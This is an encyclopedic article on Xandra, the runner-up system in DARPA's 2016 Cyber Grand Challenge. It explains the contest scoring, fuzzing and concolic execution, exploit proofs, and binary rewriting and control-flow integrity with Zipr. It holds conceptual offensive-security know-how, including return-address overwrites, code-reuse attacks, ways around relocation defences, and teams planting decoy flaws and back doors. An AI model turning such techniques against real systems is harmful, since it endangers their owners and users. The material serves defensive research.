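# Xandra, the runner-up in DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

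## The contest, its scoring rules and the team

Xandra was a computer system that found security flaws in unfamiliar programs, wrote working attacks on those flaws and repaired the programs, all without human help. GrammaTech, a software-analysis company in Ithaca, New York, and the University of Virginia built it as Team TECHx for the Cyber Grand Challenge. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched this contest between such machines in 2013. In the final, in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, seven systems attacked one another's software and defended their own over 96 rounds. Xandra came second, which earned the team $1 million. Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh start-up ForAllSecure, came first.

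Each finalist entered a machine that DARPA calls a cyber reasoning system. The systems worked on binaries, which are programs in the machine code that a processor runs, without the human-readable source code.

### Why DARPA ran the contest

A flaw in widely used software stays dangerous until somebody writes a repair and users install it. Jack Davidson, the professor who led the Virginia half of TECHx, calls this period the window of vulnerability in his lecture on the contest, *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, and puts it at days to months. According to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), analysts estimated that such flaws lasted ten months on average before anyone discovered and patched them, and Heartbleed, a bug that exposed about half a million secure web servers, lasted nearly two and a half years. Both of DARPA's figures include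 time in which no defender knew of the flaw. DARPA wanted machines to speed up both discovery and repair.

Finding and fixing software flaws was slow because people did the work. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) describe manual code analysis as an artisan process that often takes a skilled analyst weeks or months. Tools that automated parts of the job already existed, and DARPA asked entrants to combine them into one machine that could run unattended. Mike Walker, the programme manager, wanted machines that could "discover, confirm and fix software flaws within seconds" (quoted in DARPA, 2015).

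The contest's format came from capture the flag, a game that human security experts had played for more than twenty years. Each player runs a server with the same set of flawed programs, patches its own copies and tries to steal secret data (the flags) from the other players' servers.

Teams could enter on an open track, paying their own costs, or on a funded track, where DARPA supported teams it chose from written proposals. In all, 104 teams registered. After two dry runs, 28 of them took part in the qualifier in June 2015, where their machines had 24 hours to work through 131 programs. A typical contest for humans sets about ten programs over 48 hours. According to DARPA, the teams together fixed all 590 flaws that the contest's developers knew of, but that total does not show how many any one machine could fix.

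Seven teams reached the final. Besides Mayhem, Xandra faced Mechanical Phish, from the Santa Barbara hacking team Shellphish; Rubeus, from engineers at the defence company Raytheon; Galactica, from a group around the University of California, Berkeley; Jima, from two researchers at the University of Idaho; and Crspy, from disekt, a capture-the-flag team in Athens, Georgia.

### Team TECHx

GrammaTech grew out of research at Cornell University and sells tools that analyse source code and machine code. Its partnership with Virginia dates from 2010, when the two groups began work on PEASOUP ("Preventing Exploits of Software of Uncertain Provenance"), an automatic technique for hardening programs. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored the work (GrammaTech, 2016). The two groups had just finished a project for IARPA when DARPA announced its contest, and they approached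 each other about entering, according to the University of Virginia's *U.Va. Computer Scientists Reach Finals of $4M Cybersecurity Competition*.

David Melski, GrammaTech's vice president of research, led the team with Davidson. The programme for the final, DARPA's *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*, lists eight other members. Michele Co, Jason Hiser and Anh Nguyen-Tuong were scientists at Virginia, Will Hawkins was a doctoral student there, and Derek Morris had just graduated. The other three were Ducson Nguyen, Eric Rizzi and Eric Schulte.

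The University of Virginia and GrammaTech divided the work roughly into defence and attack. The university's *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge* states that Virginia supplied the software that analysed binaries, identified flaws and patched them, while GrammaTech supplied the component that proved a flaw existed by exploiting it. Virginia specialised in binary rewriting, which means changing a program's machine code directly to produce a new program that still works. Its tool for this was called Zipr.

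TECHx was one of three funded-track teams to reach the final. Virginia's own award was $719,144 and ran from May 2014 to August 2016. Published accounts differ on what the finalists received for qualifying. DARPA announced $750,000 for each of the seven, but the 2014 rules limited that prize to open-track finalists, while funded teams such as TECHx stayed on their contracts.

DARPA also built the hardware. According to Davidson, Xandra ran on 64 linked computers with a total of 1,280 processor cores and 16 terabytes of memory. To enforce the ban on human help, DARPA planned an air gap around the finalists' machines, with no wireless devices inside it and no wired connections to the outside.

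### DECREE and the two kinds of proof

The contest had its own operating system, a stripped-down extension of Linux called DECREE (the DARPA Experimental Cyber Research Evaluation Environment). An ordinary program can make hundreds of different requests to the operating system, known as system calls, to open files, start other programs and so on. DECREE had seven, according to LegitBS's technical specification, *CGCABI*: a program could end itself, send data, receive data, wait for data, claim memory, release memory and ask for random numbers, but it could not open a file. Given the same starting conditions and input, a program always behaved in exactly the same way, as LegitBS's *What is DECREE?* (2016) explains. This made crashes much easier to reproduce.

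The short list of calls made programs easier to analyse automatically and was also a safety measure. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, a team member's account, points out that the competing systems would have been useless if they had got loose, since no ordinary computer runs DECREE programs. Within these limits, the programs could be as elaborate as their writers liked, and those for the qualifier included a chess game and a particle-physics simulator.

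The unit of play was the challenge set, a deliberately flawed network service made of one or more binaries. The final used 82 challenge sets, with at most 30 in play at once. Each contained at least one memory-corruption flaw, a mistake that lets network input damage the program's memory.

A system got no credit for merely reporting a flaw. It had to submit a proof of vulnerability, a working attack that the referee ran against a rival's copy of the service. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, the organisers' account of how they designed the scoring, describe two types:

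- A Type 1 proof crashed the service in a controlled way. At the moment of the crash, the instruction pointer (the register that holds the address of the next instruction) and one other register had to contain values agreed with the referee beforehand. An attacker with that much control could usually run code of their own, so the organisers treated it as a stand-in for taking over a machine.
- A Type 2 proof leaked a secret. Every service had a page of random data at a known place in its memory, with new contents each time the program started, and the attack had to bring back four consecutive bytes from it.

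According to Davidson, Type 1 required control of at least 20 bits in each register. A random crash would match 20 given bits about once in a million tries, so crashes rarely qualified by accident.

DARPA computed the seed for the random data in public, using phrases the teams had submitted and one of its own. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) gives the TECHx phrase as "GrammaTech and UVA bring you Xandra, Defeneder [sic] of Humanity."

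### A round of play

Each round had 270 seconds of play and then a pause of at least 30 seconds for scoring, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus*, an archive of the contest's programs and results. During play the referee sent every service up to 1,050 test requests to check that it still worked, and mixed rivals' attacks among them. Each system received a copy of the traffic to its own services but could not tell from the addresses who had sent each request, so it had to distinguish attacks from legitimate requests in other ways. The traffic also gave each system thousands of realistic inputs to start from when developing its own attacks.

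To defend a service, a system could submit an altered version of the original binary and a filter to block suspicious network traffic. If it submitted either in round *n*, the service went offline and scored zero in round *n* + 1, and the new version went live in round *n* + 2. Rivals could download the replacement during the offline round and search it for remaining or new flaws. The organisers called this consensus evaluation and wanted it to encourage defences that could survive an enemy's inspection. The lost round imitated the cost to a real business of taking a service down for maintenance.

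Attacks took effect faster, because a proof of vulnerability submitted in one round ran in the next. A system could make up to ten attempts per round against each rival's copy of a service, with no penalty for failure. Price and colleagues report that one system submitted random guesses for the secret page when it had no better option, and that one guess was right.

The timetable also favoured attackers whenever a new service appeared. Under DARPA's schedule, rivals could attack the service in its second round, but a replacement could go live no earlier than the fourth, after the service had spent the third offline. Even a machine that patched instantly had to leave the original program exposed for one round.

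### The score

For each service in each round, a system earned

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

and the final total was the sum over all services and all rounds. Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the service still worked and how efficiently. Security was 2 if no rival successfully attacked the service in that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 + *n*/6, where *n* was the number of rivals whose copies of the same service the system successfully attacked.

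If Xandra kept a service fully available, no rival broke into it, and Xandra successfully attacked the same service on three of its six rivals, it earned 100 × 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 300 points. If one rival broke into Xandra's copy in the same round, the security factor fell from 2 to 1 and the score to 150. A second successful intruder did not lower the score further. The maximum was 400, for an unbreached, fully available service and successful attacks on all six rivals.

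The organisers multiplied the factors instead of adding them because a program that does nothing can easily be perfectly secure. Under multiplication, such a program scores zero. A service also scores zero in its offline round, however many successful attacks the system makes on its rivals' copies.

Availability was the lower of two figures, functionality and performance. Functionality depended on the share of the referee's tests that the replacement passed. For performance, the referee compared the replacement with the original and counted only the largest of four figures: extra memory, extra processor time, extra elapsed time (included to catch slow network filters), and a quarter of any growth in file size. The first 5% carried no penalty, but beyond that the penalty rose steeply. A replacement that used 4% more memory and 3% more processor time, in a file 16% larger, would lose nothing,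 since a quarter of 16 is 4. If it used 30% more memory, that 30% alone would determine its performance figure. Some of the services used so little memory that a single extra page, the smallest block an operating system allocates, could reduce availability to zero.

Price and colleagues meant these penalties to favour point patches, which repair one identified flaw, over generic defences, which make whole classes of attack fail without locating the flaw. Generic defences tend to add work throughout a program, and the organisers did not think that using them liberally would advance the field. The organisers did not tell the teams exactly what they were measuring, so the teams had to infer the penalties from practice matches against a "sparring partner" that DARPA provided. The organisers later conceded that some teams had modelled the performance measures wrongly.

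Unlike the qualifier, the final also gave points to a system that did nothing. In the qualifier, the referee tested every submission against attacks that the programs' own authors had written, and a team that handed back the original program scored zero. The organisers dropped those attacks for the final because they expected them to stop working once systems began replacing their binaries, so only rivals' attacks counted. A system that left a service alone and attacked nobody therefore earned 200 points in each round when no rival broke in, and 100 when one did. Such a system would lose as many points from the offline round that came with a patch as from two rounds of being breached.

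## How Xandra found and proved vulnerabilities

When a new challenge binary arrived, Xandra began fuzzing it, running it on huge numbers of mutated inputs and keeping those that reached new code or caused a crash. Other components checked the crashes and tried to build proofs of vulnerability from them, and a component called GameMaster decided which attacks to submit. Xandra also fuzzed the replacement binaries that rivals fielded. In Davidson's diagram of the system, confirmed crash locations also go to the part that patched programs, so a crash could help Xandra defend a service even if it didn't lead to an attack.

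### Hardware

According to Davidson's slides, Xandra used 10% of its computing power for management, 10% for defence and 80% for offence. The offensive work also helped defence, because the patching side used the crashes that the offensive side found.

The 64 computers formed a private cloud under OpenStack, free software for running clusters. Every job went into a common pool, and any idle worker took the next one. This spread the load without a central plan, and if one worker failed, the others carried on. The team kept trusted and untrusted workers apart, presumably because some had to run programs that rivals had altered.

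In its press release on the final, GrammaTech said Xandra had 2,400 cores, nearly twice the 1,280 on Davidson's slides. GrammaTech was almost certainly counting virtual CPUs. Many processors can run two streams of instructions on one core, which the operating system then treats as two processors. The slides list 2,560 virtual CPUs, two for each physical core. That is 160 more than GrammaTech's figure, exactly the number in four of the 64 computers. Those four may have had other duties, but neither source accounts for the difference.

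According to the press release, this hardware supported 210 "fuzzing pods" that could together perform 1.8 million fuzzing operations a second. If an operation is one run of a program on one input, Xandra could make up to 486 million runs in a 270-second round, across all the services in play. *Xandra*, a 2018 journal article by team members Nguyen-Tuong, Melski and colleagues, reports that the system still drew less power than any other finalist.

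### Inside a fuzzing pod

Each pod combined copies of AFL, a fuzzer first released by Michal Zalewski of Google, with Grace, GrammaTech's symbolic execution engine. AFL changes an input slightly, runs the program on it and records which parts of the code ran. If the altered input reaches new code, AFL keeps it and changes it further. The method is very fast, but it has trouble getting past checks for one exact value.

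Xandra included Grace to get past such checks. GrammaTech's *Hybrid Concolic Execution, Part 1 (Background)* explains the technique with a small function that takes two numbers, *x* and *y*, and fails only if *x* equals 100,000 and is less than 2*y*. If *x* is a 32-bit number, a random guess meets the first condition about once in 4.3 billion tries.

Grace first runs the function on ordinary values, say *x* = 1 and *y* = 1, and records the condition that decided the path, *x* ≠ 100,000. It then reverses that condition and passes it to a constraint solver, a program that finds values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver returns *x* = 100,000. The second run passes the first check but fails the next, because 100,000 is not less than 2*y*, which is 2. Grace keeps *x* = 100,000 and reverses the second condition to get 100,000 < 2*y*, and the solver returns a value such as *y*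 = 50,001. The third run triggers the failure. This mixture of real runs and symbolic reasoning is called concolic execution, from "concrete" and "symbolic".

Grace took about two seconds to cover every path through that function. Real programs have far more branches, and each independent branch doubles the number of possible paths, so 20 branches give more than a million paths. GrammaTech found that the time grew exponentially even on basic Unix file-handling commands.

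Pairing a fast fuzzer with a slow solver was a common answer to this problem. The Santa Barbara group behind Mechanical Phish described its version in *Driller* (2016), which uses a concolic engine only for conditions that the fuzzer cannot satisfy. On 126 programs from the qualifier, Driller identified as many vulnerabilities as the top-scoring team had, in the same time. At least three other finalists used AFL, and GrammaTech acknowledged in its account of the contest that much of Xandra's offence resembled theirs. It singled out Xandra's use of recorded traffic as apparently unique.

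### Recorded traffic and the token problem

The referee's test requests came from generators that the challenge binaries' developers had to supply, each able to produce millions of sample interactions. Xandra's recordings of this traffic made good starting points for fuzzing because they already contained commands that the program accepted. A single program could have thousands of recordings, many of them nearly identical.

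The team set up a modified copy of AFL to keep the recordings from overwhelming the other tools. It ran each recording through the program and passed on only those that reached new code. The filter helped Grace most, since Grace would otherwise have spent its time on paths it had already explored.

But the gatekeeper failed on programs that issued random tokens. GrammaTech's example is KPRCA_00001, a program DARPA released before the qualifier. In the recording, the user sends HELLO and the server replies OK with the token 5CF98744. The user sends AUTH with the same token, the server accepts it, and the user can then switch the program into its encoding mode. When Xandra replayed the user's half of this conversation on its own copy of the program, the server issued a different token, 49F589F7. The recorded input still contained 5CF98744, so the server answered with ERROR 403 and refused the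 later command as well.

Every recording ended at the same error. In the team's simulation, the gatekeeper let through only the first few of thousands of recordings, and those few differed only in how many times they failed. AFL had no realistic chance of guessing the right token, because the token's eight hexadecimal digits have about 4.3 billion possible values.

The team's solution was to compare the recorded conversation with what the program actually sent back during the replay. A token that a user has to repeat appears in both halves of the recording. If it is random, it is also missing from the new output. The gatekeeper therefore split the messages into words and computed

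suspected tokens = (recorded input ∩ recorded output) − actual output

where ∩ keeps the words that both sets share. (GrammaTech's printed formula names the input twice, but the accompanying explanation describes this calculation.) In the example, 5CF98744 is the only word in both halves of the recording, and it does not occur in the new output, so it becomes the suspect. For programs that did not communicate in text, such as a simulated storage device, the gatekeeper looked for shared sequences of bytes above a minimum length.

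Next it looked for a replacement among the words in the new output, which here are OK, 49F589F7, ERROR and 403. The right one might be in a different place from the old token or have a different length, so the team used rules of thumb to choose among them and relied on AFL's speed to try thousands of pairs. Substituting 49F589F7 for 5CF98744 changes the server's reply from ERROR 403 to OK, which matches the recording. The substitution also works on further runs because a DECREE program that starts from the same random seed issues the same token.

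The gatekeeper could not always test a substitution by checking for a matching reply. Some programs include random data unrelated to authorization in their output, so the new output never fully matches the recording. In those cases the gatekeeper used code coverage instead and kept any substitution that reached new code. The goal was then to find any new path rather than to retrace the recorded user's path, which suited a fuzzer better.

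Conversations with several tokens needed extra handling. Suppose a recording contains two tokens, and the first only opens a menu that other recordings have already reached. Replacing the first token then adds nothing to Xandra's overall code coverage. If the gatekeeper kept only inputs that increased overall coverage, it would discard the altered recording and never get to the second token, which might guard unexplored code. The gatekeeper therefore tracked coverage both across all recordings and for each recording separately. An input that increased overall coverage went straight into the common pool. One that increased coverage only for its own recording stayed with the gatekeeper, which went on to try the next token.

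### From a crash to a working attack

To score from a crash, Xandra had to turn it into one of the two proofs that the referee accepted, either control of two registers or a leak from the secret page. Davidson's diagram shows four components between the fuzzing pods and the GameMaster: a validator, a "quick exploit finder", a "symbolic exploit finder" and a "flag page detector". The slides do not explain how the two exploit finders worked, but their names suggest that Xandra made a quick attempt at an attack and also a slower one with symbolic execution. Symbolic execution suits register control well, because the solver that finds a way past a branch can also look for input bytes that put a chosen value in the instruction pointer.

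Xandra needed a separate detector for leaks, because a program can send secret data to a client without crashing, and a fuzzer that checks only for crashes will miss it. The flag-page detector presumably searched the program's output for the contents of the secret page, which Xandra could access when it ran the program on its own machines.

Exploiting a flaw could be much harder than finding it. Rogers, who wrote one of the final's programs, rated its flaw easy to discover and fix but hard to prove. An attacker had to reconstruct the heap, the memory a program allocates as it runs, and then misuse the program's own memory-allocation functions to overwrite data elsewhere.

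Kerley gave the same ratings to another program in the final, which took a starting value from its page of random data. An attack had to adapt to a different value on every run and control the size of a buffer by feeding precise inputs to an algorithm that used trigonometric functions. Token replacement alone could not do this, because it produced an input that worked on one run of Xandra's own copy, and a rival's server would be using a different random value.

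### The GameMaster

The GameMaster chose which attacks, replacement binaries and network filters to submit. It also handled rollback to earlier versions of a service. Trying an attack carried no penalty, but each replacement took the service offline for a round. Rollback mattered because a patch could do more harm than the attack it was meant to stop. In the final, according to Computerworld, Rubeus issued a patch that used so much processor time that other services slowed down, and later removed it, apparently accepting the risk of attack.

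Davidson's slides label the component "GameMaster AI" but do not mention machine learning. According to Computerworld, none of the competing systems learned as it went along, and all applied preset policies to the code they found. AFL builds on inputs that worked earlier in the same search, but it does not train a model.

### How good the attacks were

The person responsible for exploit generation wrote GrammaTech's unsigned account. The writer found it "particularly galling" that rivals "seem to have had some superior exploit-generation technology", but thought Xandra's strength was that when it found an exploit, it did so very quickly, which earned it points. Xandra ranked fourth of the seven teams on attack, which is consistent with the writer's impression that rivals were better at generating exploits.

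The scores from individual rounds offer only weak support for the second part. The analyst fuzyll extracted them from DARPA's data in *the only winning move* (2016). Xandra started well and earned more than 2,900 points in every round from 10 to 17. But most rounds counted 15 services, and a system that kept all 15 running perfectly and unbreached would earn 3,000 points without attacking anyone. Xandra's total never exceeded that defensive maximum, while Mayhem, Mechanical Phish, Rubeus and Galactica all exceeded it in some rounds. Xandra may have lost enough points through slower services or offline rounds to hide what its attacks earned, so the totals do not refute the claim about speed. But good defence could account for its strong early rounds.

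None of the machines exploited many of the 82 challenge sets in the final. In *CGC Wrapup Video*, a mailing-list post, Nighswander (2017), one of Mayhem's builders, counted 15 that Mechanical Phish exploited, the most of any system, and 11 for Mayhem, which began to malfunction around round 30.

GrammaTech's press release and the University of Virginia's *UVA Computer Scientists Win $1 Million in National Cybersecurity Challenge* both claim that Xandra also found a flaw that DARPA did not know about, and the latter adds that the audience cheered. The claim is plausible, since the people who wrote the challenge binaries could easily have added a mistake by accident. But both accounts come from the institutions that built Xandra, and neither names the program or describes the flaw. According to Davidson's slides, machines in the contest identified and patched versions of famous historical flaws,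 including one in the mail program Sendmail, in under five minutes. The slides do not attribute the Sendmail find to Xandra.

### Proteus and VERSATIL

After the contest, GrammaTech developed the technology into Proteus, a product that looks for flaws in ordinary software and patches them. In *Proteus*, a GrammaTech conference presentation, Bierman (2024) describes how the company merged more than ten separate tools into one system and moved it from the contest's simplified environment to Windows and Linux.

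Fuzzing was slower on Windows, which lacks fork, the system call that lets a Linux program copy itself. With fork, a fuzzer can load a program once and test a fresh copy each time. GrammaTech built a substitute that, according to Bierman, made fuzzing substantially faster, though users might still need extra computers to make up for poor performance on Windows.

Proteus combines fuzzing, symbolic execution and binary rewriting, as Xandra did. GrammaTech's *Harnessing AI for Cybersecurity* also describes an analysis of which crashes an attacker could exploit, and "error amplification", which adds checks to a program to make memory corruption easier to detect. The US military's Defense Innovation Unit has contracted with GrammaTech and lists Proteus in its product catalogue.

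GrammaTech's marketing claims more than its published evidence supports. In *Our Contender for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Flores Montoya claims that Proteus finds and fixes vulnerabilities "with no false positives", but the post gives no test results. On a product page, *Cybersecurity Automation for DevSecOps Pipelines*, GrammaTech credits Proteus with second place in 2016. Xandra won that place, and Flores Montoya says Proteus was developed from it later.

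GrammaTech returned to DARPA's competitions with VERSATIL, an AI Cyber Challenge entry that it built on Proteus with the University of Virginia and Carnegie Mellon University. The team received a $1 million small-business prize while VERSATIL was under development. Unlike Xandra, VERSATIL was designed to work on source code and use large language models. In Flores Montoya's design, a language model first suggests where a program might be vulnerable. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, narrows the list, and a fuzzer then tries to produce inputs that trigger flaws in the remaining places. Language models also help write the repair, which VERSATIL tests before submitting.

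## How Xandra patched and hardened programs

Xandra defended its services mostly by rewriting them. Zipr, the University of Virginia's rewriting tool, took a binary apart, added checks, rearranged the code and built a new program that was meant to behave the same for ordinary users. Some changes repaired flaws that the offensive side had found, while others hardened the whole program against undiscovered flaws.

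### Why machine code is hard to change

A programmer with the source code can add a line anywhere, because the compiler recalculates all the addresses. In a binary, the addresses are already fixed numbers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues give the example of an instruction that uses the value stored at address 143 in *Quantitative Assessment on the Limitations of Code Randomization for Legacy Binaries*. If a rewriter moves that value without updating the instruction, the program will read whatever now occupies address 143.

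The rewriter can't update every 143 it finds, because some may be ordinary numbers rather than addresses. If it misses an address, the program goes to the wrong place, and if it changes an ordinary number, it corrupts the program's data.

Computed jumps make this worse. A rewriter can adjust a direct jump because its destination is written into the instruction. A computed (or indirect) jump takes its destination from memory or a register while the program runs, perhaps from a table of functions. Even finding the instructions can be difficult, because x86 instructions vary in length and some compilers mix data in with the code. Schulte, Folts and Brown point out in *Binary Lifter Evaluation* (2022) that disassembly is undecidable, meaning no procedure can get it right for every program.

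Some earlier rewriters kept a complete copy of the original code in the new file, in case their analysis of it contained errors. Others replaced each instruction that needed changing with a jump to new code elsewhere, which then jumped back. These detours, called trampolines, slow a program down if they occur inside a loop that runs many times.

Neither method suited the Virginia group, which was working on embedded systems, the small computers inside other equipment. The group had a tool that suggested patches for possible buffer overflows (writes that run past the end of a block of memory), according to *Zipr* (Hiser, Nguyen-Tuong and Davidson, 2023). It expected many of the tool's warnings to be false alarms, so it needed patches that added little enough overhead to be applied even where they might be unnecessary.

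### How Zipr rebuilds a program

Zipr uses trampolines only at addresses that computed jumps may reach, which are much rarer than ordinary instructions. It first analyses the binary and records its instructions, functions, data and possible jump destinations in a database. Zipr can use several disassemblers at once, and if their results differ for a sequence of bytes, it keeps both readings in the database and includes both in the new program. Only the correct one runs, so the other just takes up a little space.

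Next, separate plug-ins edit the database. One might add a check before every return, and another might change how much memory each function reserves.

Finally, Zipr lays out the new program. Suppose a table in the program's data contains the address 500, where a function begins. Zipr keeps the altered function at 500 if it fits, and otherwise moves it to another address, such as 900, and places a jump to 900 at address 500. The table stays unchanged, and any computed jump that uses that entry still reaches the function. Fixed addresses like 500 are called "pinned". Zipr packs the rest of the code into the gaps between them with a best-fit algorithm, which puts each piece in the gap it fills most closely.

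Low overhead mattered in the contest because a replacement lost points if its file grew by more than 20%, or if its processor time or memory use grew by more than 5%. Hiser, Nguyen-Tuong and Davidson report in *Zipr: Efficient Static Binary Rewriting for Security* that leading rewriters that kept the original code increased file size by 100% or more, at least five times the allowance. They also report that Xandra's replacements stayed within the limits even with both relocated code and control-flow integrity.

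### Relocating code

Zipr could shuffle a program's basic blocks, which are short runs of instructions that the processor enters at the top and leaves at the bottom. This technique, called block-level instruction location in Davidson's slides, disrupts code-reuse attacks, in which an intruder combines pieces of the program's own code to do something its author never intended. The intruder has to know where those pieces are, so an attack written for the original layout will jump to the wrong places in the new one.

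In the contest, rivals could download each replacement binary and study its layout, so a machine that could rebuild its attack for the new layout would get around this protection. Relocation also did not help against the simplest Type 1 proof, which only had to crash the program with chosen values in two registers. An attacker could do that without knowing where any of the code was.

### Checking returns

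When a program calls a function, it saves the address to return to afterwards. An attacker who overflows a buffer can often overwrite that address and make the program jump wherever they choose. Control-flow integrity, which Hiser and colleagues describe as Xandra's primary defence, dealt with this simple attack.

Davidson shows how Xandra guarded against this. Zipr put a one-byte marker, 0x90, immediately after each call. On x86 processors this byte is an instruction that does nothing, so a function that returns normally passes over it without harm. Before each guarded return, the program carried out four steps:

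1. It set the top bit of the saved address to zero, confining the address to the lower half of memory.
2. It copied the address into a register.
3. It compared the byte at that address with 0x90.
4. If the byte was different, it jumped to code that ended the program. Otherwise it returned.

If an attacker overwrites the return address with a value agreed with the referee, a program without the check loads that value into the instruction pointer and crashes, which is half of a Type 1 proof. The check makes the program first try to read the byte at that address. If there is no memory there, the program still crashes, but the instruction pointer holds the address of the comparison instead of the agreed value. If there is memory but no marker, the program shuts itself down. The attack scores nothing in either case.

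DECREE programs had only one thread, or sequence of execution, so no other thread could change the address between the check and the return, as can happen in multi-threaded software.

The checks take time, and programs return from functions constantly, so Xandra used formal methods to identify computed jumps, calls and returns that an attacker could not misuse, and left those unguarded. The team called this selective control-flow integrity. Davidson gives no example of a check that Xandra dropped, but an example that Wang and colleagues use in another context illustrates the reasoning. A program stores the addresses of two functions in an array that can't change. It divides an input by two and uses the remainder, which must be 0 or 1, to choose between them. Whatever the attacker sends, the program can only call one of the two intended functions, so it doesn't need a check before the call.

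The remaining checks were coarse because Xandra put all the permitted destinations of computed jumps, calls and returns into a single class. A function could therefore return to the point after any call in the program, even an unrelated one. A published attack called Out of Control exploits coarse checks by chaining permitted destinations together. The one-byte marker, 0x90, was also easy to match by accident. The same value can occur inside a longer instruction, and an x86 processor can start executing from the middle of an instruction. Unless the rewriter had removed such bytes, the check would have accepted their addresses.

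Some attacks don't divert the program, so checks on jumps can't stop them. For example, an attacker who can change the address from which a program reads its reply may be able to make it send out the secret page, which is a Type 2 proof.

Even so, Davidson counts only one time in the final when a rival got past Xandra's defences, on one service in one round. That is impressive, but rivals successfully attacked only 20 of the 82 challenge sets across all the teams' servers, so many of the defences may never have faced a working attack.

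### Patching known flaws

Xandra could add a point patch for a flaw that had caused a crash. A component called Daffy analysed the crashes as the program ran. In Davidson's diagram, Daffy supplies the patching tool with validated crash sites and "inferred bounds", presumably the limits of the memory that the faulty instruction should have used. For instance, if a program copied a 200-byte message into a 64-byte buffer, a patch could check the message's length before the copy and reject anything over 64 bytes.

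Starting from a crash helped to avoid needless repairs. Schmidt wrote a contest program about running a parking-meter business and filled it with integer overflows, in which a number becomes too large for the space that holds it and wraps round to a small one. Most were harmless, and the referee's tests relied on some of them. The dangerous one was in the code that reserved memory, where an overflow could produce a block too small for its contents. Blocking every overflow would have broken the service, but a crash pointed towards the one that needed fixing.

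Point patches could only cover flaws that Xandra's fuzzers had reached. Generic defences didn't require a crash, so Xandra could add them to a program before finding any flaws in it. Davidson's diagram shows both kinds of protection going into the finished replacement program.

### Saving resources and hindering rivals

Xandra also optimised its binaries, which presumably won back some of the time and space that the security checks used. The organisers had unintentionally made such savings easier. Price and colleagues explain that the organisers had padded each challenge binary with a PDF document and code that computed a checksum over it, to soften the penalties on very small programs. Manouchehri (2017) identifies the document as `CGC_Extended_Application.pdf` in *Re*, a post on a security mailing list.

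The services didn't need the PDF or the checksum. If the checksum took up 10% of a program's running time, a team that removed it could add checks that took 15% of the original time and still stay within the 5% slowdown allowed without penalty. Removing the PDF made similar room in the file. Teams could discover this during testing before the final, and many of the replacements they fielded used fewer resources than the originals. Price and colleagues do not name the teams that removed the padding.

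Davidson's list also includes "anti-analysis techniques", meant to make Xandra's replacements harder for rivals to study. The slides give no details, but Price and colleagues report that one unnamed team planted an obvious buffer overflow in most of its replacements. The faulty code was reachable in common analysis tools but not on the contest's hardware, because the two handled one processor instruction differently. Several rivals wasted attacks on it. Multiple teams also hid back doors in their replacements in case a competitor copied a patched binary for its own use, but no competitor did.

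The last item on Davidson's list is network defences. Most teams avoided network filters, and some told the organisers afterwards that they couldn't predict how much a filter would slow a service. The few filters that teams used were simple ones that cut off any connection containing data that looked like a reference to the secret page. These filters at least addressed the leaks that control-flow integrity missed.

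### The dispute over generic defences

The organisers wanted machines that understood and corrected flaws, and thought generic defences merely masked them. Price and colleagues concede that the resource penalties alone could not force competitors to patch individual flaws in such small programs.

The organisers had a reasonable case, because Xandra's return check stops an attack by ending the program and leaves the bug in place. On a real server, an attacker could send the same input repeatedly to keep the service down. The Virginia group later worked on this problem in a DARPA project with Apogee Software. It used Zipr to make programs keep a record of their recent inputs, so that they could recognise and ignore any input that had already caused a security violation.

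Xandra's builders, Hiser and colleagues, attribute its security score, the best in the final, to Zipr and selective control-flow integrity. Xandra also came second in availability, so the protection didn't make its services unusably slow. The ranking doesn't show how much control-flow integrity contributed, because Xandra used it together with relocation and point patches. Still, there is a strong practical argument for generic defences, since they can mask flaws that the defender hasn't found. A machine can only write a point patch for a flaw it has found, and the machines in the final missed most of them.

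The padding weakens this argument somewhat, because a defender could free up capacity by removing needless work, such as a pointless checksum, from the contest programs. Ordinary software seldom contains such work, so Zipr's overhead on real programs is a better test than its performance in the final.

### Weaknesses of relocated code

Relocation by rewriting also has a more general weakness. Rewriters can't find every address in a program's data with certainty, so they usually leave the data alone and translate old addresses into new ones as the program runs. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker with a copy of the original program can exploit this by supplying a function's old address, which the rewritten program will translate into the new one.

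Wang and colleagues tested how much this mattered on contest programs that other researchers had adapted for Linux. Of 241 programs, 34 contained computed function calls, and 27 of those came with Type 1 proofs that an attacker could use as a starting point. They concluded that 20 of the 27 would remain exploitable after relocation. In 15, an attacker could misuse the program's own functions, and in another five, an attacker could make a system call with malicious arguments. The remaining seven lacked suitable code. In On_Sale, one of the vulnerable programs, an attacker could use a buffer overflow to directly call the function that updates product prices and change any price.

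The study didn't test Zipr, and it assumed that the programs had no separate control-flow integrity. But Zipr's pinned addresses serve a similar purpose to the translation, so the problem probably applies to Zipr too. Xandra's coarse check might not have helped much, because it allowed computed calls to any function that the program normally reaches that way. In the contest, unlike in real life, changing a price would have earned a rival nothing unless the attack also produced a controlled crash or leaked the secret page.

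### Zipr after the contest

Zipr at first slowed larger programs by well over the contest's limits. *Zipr++*, a 2017 paper by Hiser, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues, reported that rewriting slowed SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of demanding programs, by 15% on average when Zipr placed the code at random. Much of the slowdown came from return addresses that were pinned because the original Zipr couldn't update the tables of these addresses that languages such as C++ use to recover from errors. Once it could, the slowdown fell to 7%. Keeping related blocks close together reduced it to 3%, but gave up some of the randomness that makes relocation useful for security.

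The group released Zipr as open-source software in 2019, after removing its dependence on IDA Pro, a commercial disassembler. Schulte, Folts and Brown later compared it with seven other rewriters, and with nine in a revised version of the study. They tested the rewriters on 3,344 Linux binaries, made by compiling 34 programs in different ways. The comparison was not entirely independent, since Schulte had been a member of Team TECHx and GrammaTech makes one of the other rewriters, ddisasm.

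| Test in the revised study | Zipr | ddisasm |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten without changes, then passed a very simple test | 100% | 86% |
| Rewritten to support fuzzing, then ran correctly | 48% | 70% |

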